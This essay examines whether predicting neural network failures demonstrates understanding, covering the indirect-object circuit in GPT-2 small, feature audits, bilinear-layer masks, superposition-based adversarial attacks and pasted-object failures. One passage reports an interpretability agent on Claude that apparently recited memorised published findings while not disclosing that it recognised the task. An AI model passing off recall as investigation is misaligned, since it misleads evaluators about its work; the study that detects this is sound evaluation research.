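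$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the version of the model that best fits the known data, and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one account of a network's errors has 3 adjustable parameters and reaches a log probability of −52, while a more flexible account has 12 and reaches −46. The flexible account fits the known errors better, but it scores −58 against the simpler account's −55, so we should expect the simpler one to do better on new inputs.

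In Hitchcock and Sober's main example, Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers. If the two propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their theories' scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. Her success matters when we don't know which theories they proposed or how they built them, because it is then evidence that she did not overfit.

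Explanations of networks are usually in a similar position, because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in a sentence like "These components detect repeated names." The researcher may have made many small choices about which components to include, which inputs to count as typical and which errors to set aside. A correct prediction on new inputs is some evidence that they didn't fit those choices to accidents of the inputs they had already studied.

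Prediction also adds less when the pattern is obvious. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly predicts 99 apparently random coin tosses, and someone else who watches the 99 tosses and then recites them. Both then predict the next toss. We would trust the predictor far more, because 99 lucky guesses are so unlikely that the predictor probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that heads and tails alternate. In that case we would trust both people about equally, because anyone who has watched the tosses can see the pattern.

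John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance is more credible only because the person proposing it usually has other grounds for it. On this view, an observer who can inspect a researcher's experiments on a circuit should weigh those experiments directly and ignore when the prediction was made.

Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that, other things being equal, we should be more confident that data are accurate when a hypothesis was built to fit them than when it predicted them. A scientist who has already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to fabricate data or drop measurements that don't fit, while a scientist without one can build a hypothesis to suit whatever the data show. Dellsén considers this advantage compatible with those that others claim for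 prediction.

If a network's weights are public, fabricated results are a minor worry, because anyone can run the same inputs. Selective reporting is harder to catch. A researcher who predicts that a certain kind of sentence will make the network fail could try thirty wordings and publish only the five that did. To prevent this, the researcher has to specify in advance how they will sample the inputs, as well as what the inputs have in common.

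### A circuit for choosing between two names

Kevin Wang and four colleagues come fairly close to this standard in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny compared with today's models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next.

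The task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Because a difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, this corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

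GPT-2 small is a transformer, a type of network in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head attends to the tokens it takes the most information from. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of these heads are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task, and that together they carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

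In the example, this starts at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads there attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads provide the same information less directly, through the token after the first "John". At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal steers their attention away from John, so they mostly copy Mary.

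Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with the outputs of the same heads on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the effect on the logit difference. They also tested whether Name Movers copy names in general, by calculating what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

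### Repeating the second name

If the network rules out John because his name occurs twice, it should have trouble when Mary's name also occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore took a passage in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, and inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the two events. They wrote five such remarks, all unrelated to the rest of the passage. In the control, the remark is about John instead.

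| Passages | Mentions of John | Mentions of Mary | Logit difference | Probability of Mary | John scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 2 | 1 | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Control: extra mention of John | 3 | 1 | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Repeating Mary's name raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, so Mary was only about 3.4 times as probable as John. In the control, the error rate fell slightly, to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the failures.

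The study thus has a family of inputs, a named wrong output and a good control. It lacks an expected error rate, which would have been informative, and the paper reports no prediction written down before the test. Taken literally, the three-step procedure discards both names in these passages and has nothing left to output. Someone who took it for the whole mechanism might have predicted errors in about half of the passages and a logit difference near zero, but the network still scored Mary above John in 76.6% of them. The effect was in the direction implied by the claim about duplicate detection, but the simple version of that claim would have overstated the effect's size.

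Wang and colleagues' claim about the mechanism led them to passages where the network fails, but they conceded that people could have found these passages without the circuit, given enough effort. They also wrote that they did not fully understand what the network does with the passages. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern doesn't arise in the sentences the researchers used to work out the circuit, so their analysis doesn't cover it.

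The circuit has gaps on ordinary sentences too. With all the other heads disabled by fixing their outputs at average values, the circuit came within 0.46 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56. But a circuit may perform well while leaving out some heads, because several heads can do the same job. When all three Name Movers were removed, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight of these backup heads were added to the circuit.

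Wang and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If a circuit contains everything the network uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should affect both equally. This held approximately when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type. They then used a greedy search, which chose heads to remove one at a time to make the circuit and the network differ as much as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets the search found combined two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a head from an early layer, and they could not say what the circuit was missing.

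So a search that required no understanding of the circuit found a weakness that the more interpretable tests had missed. This weakness makes the circuit a poor basis for exact predictions, especially about what happens when several heads stop working, though it doesn't refute the claim that the network detects duplicates. The circuit also leaves out the network's other main components, its MLP layers, and the network can't do the task when all the MLP layers except the first are disabled.

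### Correct predictions without insight

Someone who had never looked inside GPT-2 small could have predicted the effect of repeating Mary's name just by thinking about the task. They might guess that the network favours whichever name has occurred less often, which is Mary in the original sentences. A second mention of Mary produces a tie, and a third mention of John makes the choice clearer. This guess fits all three rows of the table, including the slight improvement in the control.

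To rule out such guesses, the examiner should ask about inputs on which the guess and the mechanism claim disagree. One such input might be a passage that mentions Mary three times and John twice. A guess based on counting would favour John, but the three-step procedure discards both names, as it does when each occurs twice. The examiner could also ask people who know the task but have not studied the network to predict the same results, and credit the researcher only for predicting better than these people.

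Another way to cheat is to run the search first and write the prediction afterwards. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over novel prediction, discusses a scientist who presents a result she already has as a prediction. It cites the view that lying about this is akin to fabricating experimental results. With a small language model, a researcher could do this in an afternoon by trying a few hundred variations of a sentence, keeping the ones that make the model fail and looking for something they have in common. A date on the prediction doesn't help, because it shows when the researcher wrote it but not what they had already run.

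An examiner could instead keep the network and log every input that the researcher submits. But adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another, as Szegedy and colleagues found, so the researcher could search on a similar network without using the one under test. To rule this out, the examiner could also run the predicted inputs on similar networks and count only failures specific to the network under test. More strictly, the examiner could require the researcher to calculate the failure from the weights without running the network on any data.

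Recitation has become a problem because language models now do some interpretability research themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a circuit does. The agent proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and revises the hypotheses, averaging 14.2 tool calls per component. They tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already analysed, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with the experts.

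Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without any experiments. It listed the types of head, their functions, and the layer and number of individual heads. It made some mistakes, such as listing five heads as Duplicate Token Heads when Wang and colleagues had put only three of them in that group, but it clearly knew the published result. This had not been obvious from its earlier analysis, where it had not said that it recognised the task and had avoided Wang and colleagues' terminology in most of its explanations. On a different task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not report knowing the published circuit but still guessed a procedure much like it.

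To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed the results of its experiments with randomly shuffled versions of the same results, in varying proportions. If the agent had only been reciting from memory, the noise should have made little difference. Its accuracy stayed about the same until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because the agent may have been reciting or may have recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

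A student who reads about the circuit and works out that repeating Mary's name will cause errors has insight, even if it is second-hand. But the paper that describes the circuit also contains the adversarial passages, so an agent could recite them without working anything out. It could also recite published mistakes. Earlier researchers had described a head in another model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues re-examined it on a sample of 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

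A simple defence against memorised answers would be to renumber the heads. A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so an examiner can change their order without changing what the network does. An agent that keeps using the published numbers is probably relying on memory. Renumbering wouldn't detect recited passages, which don't depend on the numbering. To detect those, the examiner needs to choose a network or a behaviour that nobody has written about, and ask for predictions about inputs that appear in no paper.

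### Reading failures from activations

Even someone who doesn't know the mechanism can make an honest and accurate advance prediction. For example, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences from the indirect-object task and compared its activations, the values it computes internally, between successes and failures. They took the 768 numbers that represent each token as it enters one of the later layers and fed them to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. This autoencoder has 24,576 features, and the public website Neuronpedia provides automatically generated labels for them.

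The network failed on 61 sentences, or 20.3%. This rate isn't comparable with the 0.7% in the circuit study, because the audit counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. A continuation such as "the driver" would count as a failure even if the network scored Mary far above John.

With so many features, some will differ between successes and failures by chance. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi corrected for the number of comparisons, and 146 features still differed significantly. The strongest of these was active on 42 of the 61 failures but only 3 of the 239 successes. Its label on Neuronpedia refers to cryptographic keys. Every sentence in the set mentions one of eight objects that John might hand over, and the feature was active almost exclusively on "the keys". The network failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

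They first considered an obvious explanation, that the word "keys" activates a feature representing cryptography, which interferes with the choice of name. This fit everything they had seen and implied that removing the feature should restore the right answers. They subtracted the feature's contribution at every token and reran the 45 sentences. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct sentences to two. This ruled out the simplest version of the explanation, but the cause may still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together, and the feature may only be a by-product.

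Two further checks counted against the feature. The first used simple classifiers trained to tell failures from successes, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the 100 strongest features scored 0.927, while one using the original 768 numbers scored 0.929, so the features made the pattern easier to read without making failures easier to predict. The second check compared five sets of sentences, each generated from a different random seed. The failure rate with keys was between 75.0% and 93.3% in every set, but the cryptography feature ranked first only in the original set.

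These classifiers need activations from running the network on the sentence itself, so they can't predict failures in advance. With the keys, however, anyone can now predict that GPT-2 small will fail on about 85% of new sentences of this type if the object is "the keys", and on fewer than 10% if it is one of the other seven. This prediction specifies a family of inputs, a rate and a control, and it counts any first word other than the right name as the wrong output. It would probably come true. As with the alternating coin tosses, the pattern is plain enough that a person who found it by looking at the results can predict as well as anyone. But neither that person nor Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi can say what in the network makes the keys so difficult.

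## Deriving the failure from the weights

Someone who calculates a failure from a network's weights, without running the network, can't have found it by trial and error and explained it afterwards. Few networks allow this kind of calculation, because most layers apply a nonlinear function to every value they compute, which makes it hard to trace how the weights turn inputs into outputs. The clearest attempts use networks with an unusually simple layer, or toy networks small enough for researchers to see how they arrange information.

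### A layer made of products

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinear function with multiplication. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs, $Wx$ and $Vx$, and multiplies them entry by entry. Each result is a sum of products of two inputs, and so is any weighted total of the results. In a digit classifier with one such layer, the score for a given digit is therefore

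$$s(x) = x^\top Q x = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

The matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights and the chosen digit. Its entry $Q_{ij}$ is the effect that inputs $i$ and $j$ being active together has on the score. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, we can replace $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ with their average without changing the score, which makes $Q$ symmetric.

A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. An eigenvector $v$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $Qv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If every eigenvector has length 1, the score becomes

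$$s(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs. An image that matches the pattern gets a higher score if the eigenvalue is positive and a lower score if it is negative.

An invented network takes two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $2a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2$. The matrix for this score has two eigenvectors: "both pixels equally bright", with eigenvalue 3, and "one bright, the other equally negative", with eigenvalue 1. Among images of the same length, those with two equal pixels therefore score highest, which we can work out without running the network on any image.

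Pearce and colleagues did this for MNIST digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but one responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke.

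Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose answer was already known. In 2023 Stephen Casper had challenged researchers to work out the rule behind a network that labels MNIST images "true" or "false". The rule is that an image is true if it closely resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Two researchers had solved the puzzle using several methods, the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes this similarity. They couldn't apply the method to Casper's original network because it isn't bilinear.

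The full set of eigenvectors is exactly equivalent to the layer, and information is lost only if the small ones are dropped. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, is only an approximation, and removing well-chosen heads exposed large gaps in it. The meaning of the eigenvectors is less certain. One of the eigenvectors for the digit 1 combines strokes at two different slants, and because the formula squares each match, an image with either slant raises the score.

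### Building a mask without running the network

To make the classifier fail, Pearce and colleagues constructed masks, fixed patterns that they could add to any image to make the network read it as a chosen digit. The obvious mask for turning images into 3s would be the top eigenvector for 3. But eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding this pattern could also raise the score for an 8. They avoided this as follows:

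1. Calculate $Q$ from the weights and find its eigenvectors.
2. Collect the top ten positive eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Calculate the pseudoinverse $V^+$, which generalises the inverse to matrices that aren't square, and take the row that corresponds to the chosen eigenvector.
4. Add this row to the image as the mask.

The resulting mask $m_i$ satisfies $v_i \cdot m_i = 1$ and $v_j \cdot m_i = 0$ for the other nine eigenvectors, so it activates one pattern without activating the others. In a made-up example, suppose the pattern for a 3 is $(1, 0)$ and the pattern for an 8 is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding the 3 pattern to an image raises the image's dot product with the 3 pattern by 1, but it also raises the dot product with the 8 pattern by 0.6. Adding the mask $(1, -0.75)$ has the same effect on the first dot product and none on the second, because $0.6 \times 1 - 0.8 \times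 0.75 = 0$. The $-0.75$ is there only to cancel the 8, and similar cancellation may be why the real masks don't look like digits even when the eigenvectors do.

None of the four steps involves training the network or running it on an input. Pearce and colleagues ran the network only afterwards, to see whether the masks worked. They had trained it on noisy images to make it more robust, and they averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors. Accuracy fell, and the network misread more images as the intended digit.

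They compared the masks with copies whose pixels they had shuffled at random. The shuffled copies reduced accuracy much less, so the effect depends on where the changes are as well as on how large they are. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found that heavy random noise does far less damage to an MNIST network than small changes chosen by search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that using the eigenvectors reveals anything a gradient attack would miss.

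A second mask makes better use of the explanation. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels around the edge are almost always black. A weight on a black pixel, whose value is 0, has no effect on the score, so training does little to correct it. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had found in *Weight-based Decomposition* that networks trained without extra constraints have eigenvectors with large values in this border, probably because the networks overfit to a few unusual images. Adding noise during training removed these values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

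Pearce and colleagues used this overfitting to attack a network trained without noise. Their mask changed only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and it again did more damage than random versions. They wrote that they could build the mask by hand instead of optimising it because they could see the pattern in the eigenvectors. The explanation can also be tested, because if untrained weights at the border cause the failure, the same kind of mask should do little to a network trained with noise. A gradient attack that happened to change the border would not have suggested this test unless someone looked at its output and asked why.

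### Reaching the same direction by search

Suppose a researcher gives an examiner a pattern that strongly raises the score for a 3 and says it is the top eigenvector of $Q$. A search could have found the same pattern by starting with a random input and repeatedly using backpropagation to get the gradient of the score, stepping in that direction and rescaling the input to its original length.

The gradient of $x^\top Q x$ is $2Qx$. With a step size of $\alpha$, each round therefore replaces $x$ with

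$$\frac{x + 2\alpha Qx}{\|x + 2\alpha Qx\|} = \frac{(I + 2\alpha Q)\,x}{\|(I + 2\alpha Q)\,x\|}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by the same matrix again and again and rescaling it each time is power iteration, a standard way to calculate eigenvectors. The matrix $I + 2\alpha Q$ has the same eigenvectors as $Q$, and each round multiplies the part of $x$ that lies along eigenvector $i$ by $1 + 2\alpha\lambda_i$. If the steps are small enough, the part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates.

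For example, we can describe each image in the two-pixel network by how much of the two patterns it contains instead of by its pixels. $Q$ then becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Suppose the search starts from $(0.6, 0.8)$ with a step size of 0.5. Each round multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 2 before rescaling.

| Round | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.72 |
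| 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 2.38 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.32) | 2.80 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.16) | 2.95 |

The highest possible score at this length is 3, at $(1, 0)$, the top eigenvector. The search gets close within three rounds without calculating $Q$. It fails only in special cases, such as starting from $(0, 1)$, where the gradient points along the second eigenvector and the search never leaves it. A random starting point practically never lies along that eigenvector.

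Even black-box search can recover everything in a single bilinear layer of this kind. An image with only pixel $i$ lit has the score $Q_{ii}$, and an image with pixels $i$ and $j$ lit has the score $Q_{ii} + Q_{jj} + 2Q_{ij}$. With 784 pixels, 307,720 queries are enough to calculate the whole matrix if the network returns its raw scores. Someone who had never seen the weights could therefore falsely claim to have read $Q$ from them.

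The pattern alone therefore can't show how anyone obtained it, but the eigenvectors and eigenvalues together contain much more information. Anyone who has them can calculate the score of any image, including images an attack would never try. They also show that no input of length 1 can score above 3 in the example, whereas a search that stops at 2.95 can't rule out a better input. Finally, they show which pattern would score highest if the first were missing.

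A searcher who knows that the score is a quadratic function can gain the same insight as someone who starts from the weights. They would recognise the end point as an eigenvector, read its eigenvalue from the score, and repeat the search at right angles to it to find the next one. Starting from the weights doesn't guarantee that insight, since a program can carry out all four steps of the mask construction for a user who has never heard of eigenvectors, just as people can run FGSM without knowing the idea behind it. An examiner testing for insight would do better to ask for the score of a new image than for another mask.

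These exact calculations are practical only in shallow networks. With two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. In a network with 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 first-layer patterns for each digit, and a third layer would raise that to 27 million. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues consider the full decomposition unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic language models, which also contain attention.

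Pearce and colleagues found a readable mechanism in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. It responds to a word such as "not" together with a negative sentiment, and makes words like "good" more likely. Two eigenvectors approximated it reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.66 to the real values. They chose this example because it was clear. They also had to train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations to find the features involved, so the claim doesn't come from the weights alone. They didn't use the mechanism to construct sentences on which the model fails.

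### Features that share directions

The masks were designed to avoid overlap between patterns, but an attacker can also exploit overlap. Networks often represent more features, such as "has wheels", than they have dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, and only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with each other. But an attacker can combine features that rarely occur together, so that their small overlaps with another feature add up and the network responds as if that feature were present.

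Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived attacks from this overlap in a toy network. Its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for different classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the inputs into a smaller number of dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. To turn an answer of $j$ into $k$ with the smallest possible change, an attacker should change the inputs in proportion to

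$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, even if that class seems unrelated to $j$ or $k$.

A hypothetical network has four classes but only two dimensions. Classes 1 to 4 point east, north, west and south, and each has one input. An example with evidence (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) becomes the point (0.5, 0.1), because west cancels part of east and south cancels part of north. The point is closest to east, so the network correctly outputs class 1. The formula for changing the output to class 2 lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raises it for classes 2 and 3, all by the same amount. A change of 0.12 gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.22, 0.08). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the point is now (0.26, 0.34), which is closest to north, so the network outputs class 2. With four dimensions, each class could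 have its own direction, and the network would still output class 1 because 0.48 is greater than 0.42.

Stevinson and colleagues checked whether PGD finds the same attacks. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored 0.00. They concluded that PGD systematically exploits superposition.

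The match is less impressive than it looks, because the toy network is linear. Its scores are $W_d W_e x$, where the rows of $W_d$ are the class directions, so $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$ is the gradient of the difference between the scores for classes $k$ and $j$, just as the weights are the gradient in the linear digit scorer. PGD follows a closely related gradient, and the two would agree well in any linear network, with or without superposition. Superposition explains why the gradient includes inputs for unrelated classes.

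Experiments that changed the amount of superposition provide stronger evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned separate directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They failed because any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer, so it didn't count as an attack. With a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes made the network less robust. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

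They also predicted when an attack on one network would work on another. Rotating all the directions together leaves the overlaps between them unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. In the experiment, they varied which inputs tended to be active together during training. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks carried over. When a regular pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% carried over.

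Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. Their toy networks are trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making features rarer, which lets a network represent more of them, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Making features rarer also changes the data, so they then trained networks to resist attacks while keeping feature rarity fixed. These networks used less superposition, and their features overlapped about half as much on average. Some were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps also matters.

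### An image drawn by eye

In all these experiments, a gradient or a formula determined the attack. Wilkinson and Anley, two researchers at the security company NCC Group, instead drew one by hand in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. They trained an MNIST classifier with two branches that use the same features, but one branch compresses them through a two-dimensional layer before classifying the digit. The compression barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits, which was 94.34% for that branch and 95.81% for the other.

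With two dimensions, one can plot every feature as an arrow. The arrows for 5 lie between those for 3 and those for 0. A picture with features of both a 3 and a 0 but none of a 5 should therefore produce a point in the region for 5. Wilkinson and Anley drew a 3 combined with a 0 in pure black and white. The squeezed branch classified it as a 5, while the other branch leaned towards 3.

This comes close to what the criterion's supporters had in mind. The plot implied a particular wrong answer, the image needed no exact pixel values, and the branch without the bottleneck served as a control. But Wilkinson and Anley report single examples without a success rate, so we don't know how often other drawings of a 3 and a 0 would work. They also labelled each arrow by checking which digits activated the feature in a batch of 64 test images, so the claim depends partly on running the network. A two-dimensional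 layer is also far simpler than any layer in a practical classifier.

### Superposition in larger classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same effects in vision transformers, image classifiers with 12 layers. They inserted a bottleneck before the final layer and used that layer's weights, without any images, to calculate how an attack from one class to another should affect the scores of all the other classes. They then ran PGD and compared the prediction with how the pixel changes affected those scores. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the match.

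| Dimensions in the bottleneck (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The weights predict an attack's side effects well in the networks that classify worst, but poorly in the one that classifies best. Some of the correlation at two dimensions also follows from how the final layer works. Each score is the overlap between a class direction and the network's internal state, so the prediction holds whenever an attack moves that state from the original class towards the target. A successful attack has to do something like this, and with only two dimensions there are few other directions in which to move the state. The predictions also cover only scores, whereas a person constructing the image would need to know which pixels to change.

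The bottleneck isn't essential. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without one, using increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, so changing the training changed how well the geometry predicts attacks. This isn't evidence that overlap between features causes most adversarial examples in such networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks.

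Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its activations, assuming that superposition makes this harder. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions. They could think of no explanation other than less superposition, but a robust network may ignore fine detail in the image, which could leave its activations less varied and easier to reconstruct.

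Images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage of the network as clean images did. The researchers expected such an increase if attacks work by combining many small overlaps. FGSM, the single-step attack, increased the number by only 2% at the same stage. However, a strong attack may activate more features just because it pushes the network's internal values far outside their normal range, regardless of how the attack works.

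Gorton and Lewis changed ResNet18's robustness and observed a proxy for superposition. To show that superposition makes the network vulnerable, they would have to reduce superposition directly and see whether attacks became harder. They acknowledge that they cannot do this in a real model.

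## Explaining the failure in human terms

A person can calculate an attack exactly and still be unable to describe it to anyone else. Pearce and colleagues used a bilinear layer to derive masks that fooled a digit classifier, but the masks didn't look like digits, and nobody could have drawn one from a verbal description. A stricter criterion would therefore require whoever finds a failure to explain it in terms other people can understand.

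People often accept wrong descriptions, so a better test is whether they can use them. Suppose a researcher writes that pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale makes a network classify it as a great white shark. An examiner gives this sentence to someone who has photographs and an image editor, but no search program and no access to the network, and asks for 100 new pictures that the network will misclassify in the same way. A second person gets the same materials and the same sentence, with "tennis ball" in place of "baseball". The description passes if the first person's pictures cause this error much more often than the second person's.

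### Pasting objects into photographs

Researchers have run experiments much like this on image classifiers, although they usually made the pictures themselves. The whale example comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which studied an ImageNet classifier called InceptionV1. An activation atlas is a map of what one layer responds to. To make one, the team collected about a million activations, arranged them in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together, and filled each cell of a grid with a synthetic picture of what the activations there respond to. They could then compare the cells that contribute to two related classes.

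"Activation Atlas" compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and found a detector that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network recognised scuba divers' air tanks with its detectors for steam locomotives. A third suggested that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan would change the answer to "wok", though this patch had a weaker effect.

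Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two of every five images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each patch raised this to about one in two. The lower figure is the fairer test of the description, since choosing corners and sizes this way involves a small search. They also compared each patch with one made of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering up the original object. They acknowledged that patches made by optimisation work far more reliably, that many comparisons between classes suggest no usable patch, and that they had tested only one network.

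The three examples are not equally good evidence. Many people could guess that noodles make a pan look like a wok, but hardly anyone asked to turn a whale into a shark would suggest a baseball. Someone who knows nothing about the network is therefore much less likely to predict the baseball's effect correctly.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had a program write the descriptions. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, the program searched for a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that picked out the parts of images where the unit was active. It scored each formula by intersection over union:

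$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these holds}}$$

If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a formula is true of 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Single concepts averaged 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts averaged 0.099, so even the longer descriptions fit loosely. The program counted a unit as active only when its value was in the top 0.5% of that unit's values. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that such descriptions are incomplete because they cover only the highest activations.

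Loose descriptions were still enough to construct some failures by hand. One unit that contributes to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit that contributes to "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

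The blue water also fooled several other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests that the photographs caused the failure. Someone who had studied only the training data might have predicted it. The igloo did not have the same effect across networks, so it is better evidence that the description captured something about this particular ResNet-18.

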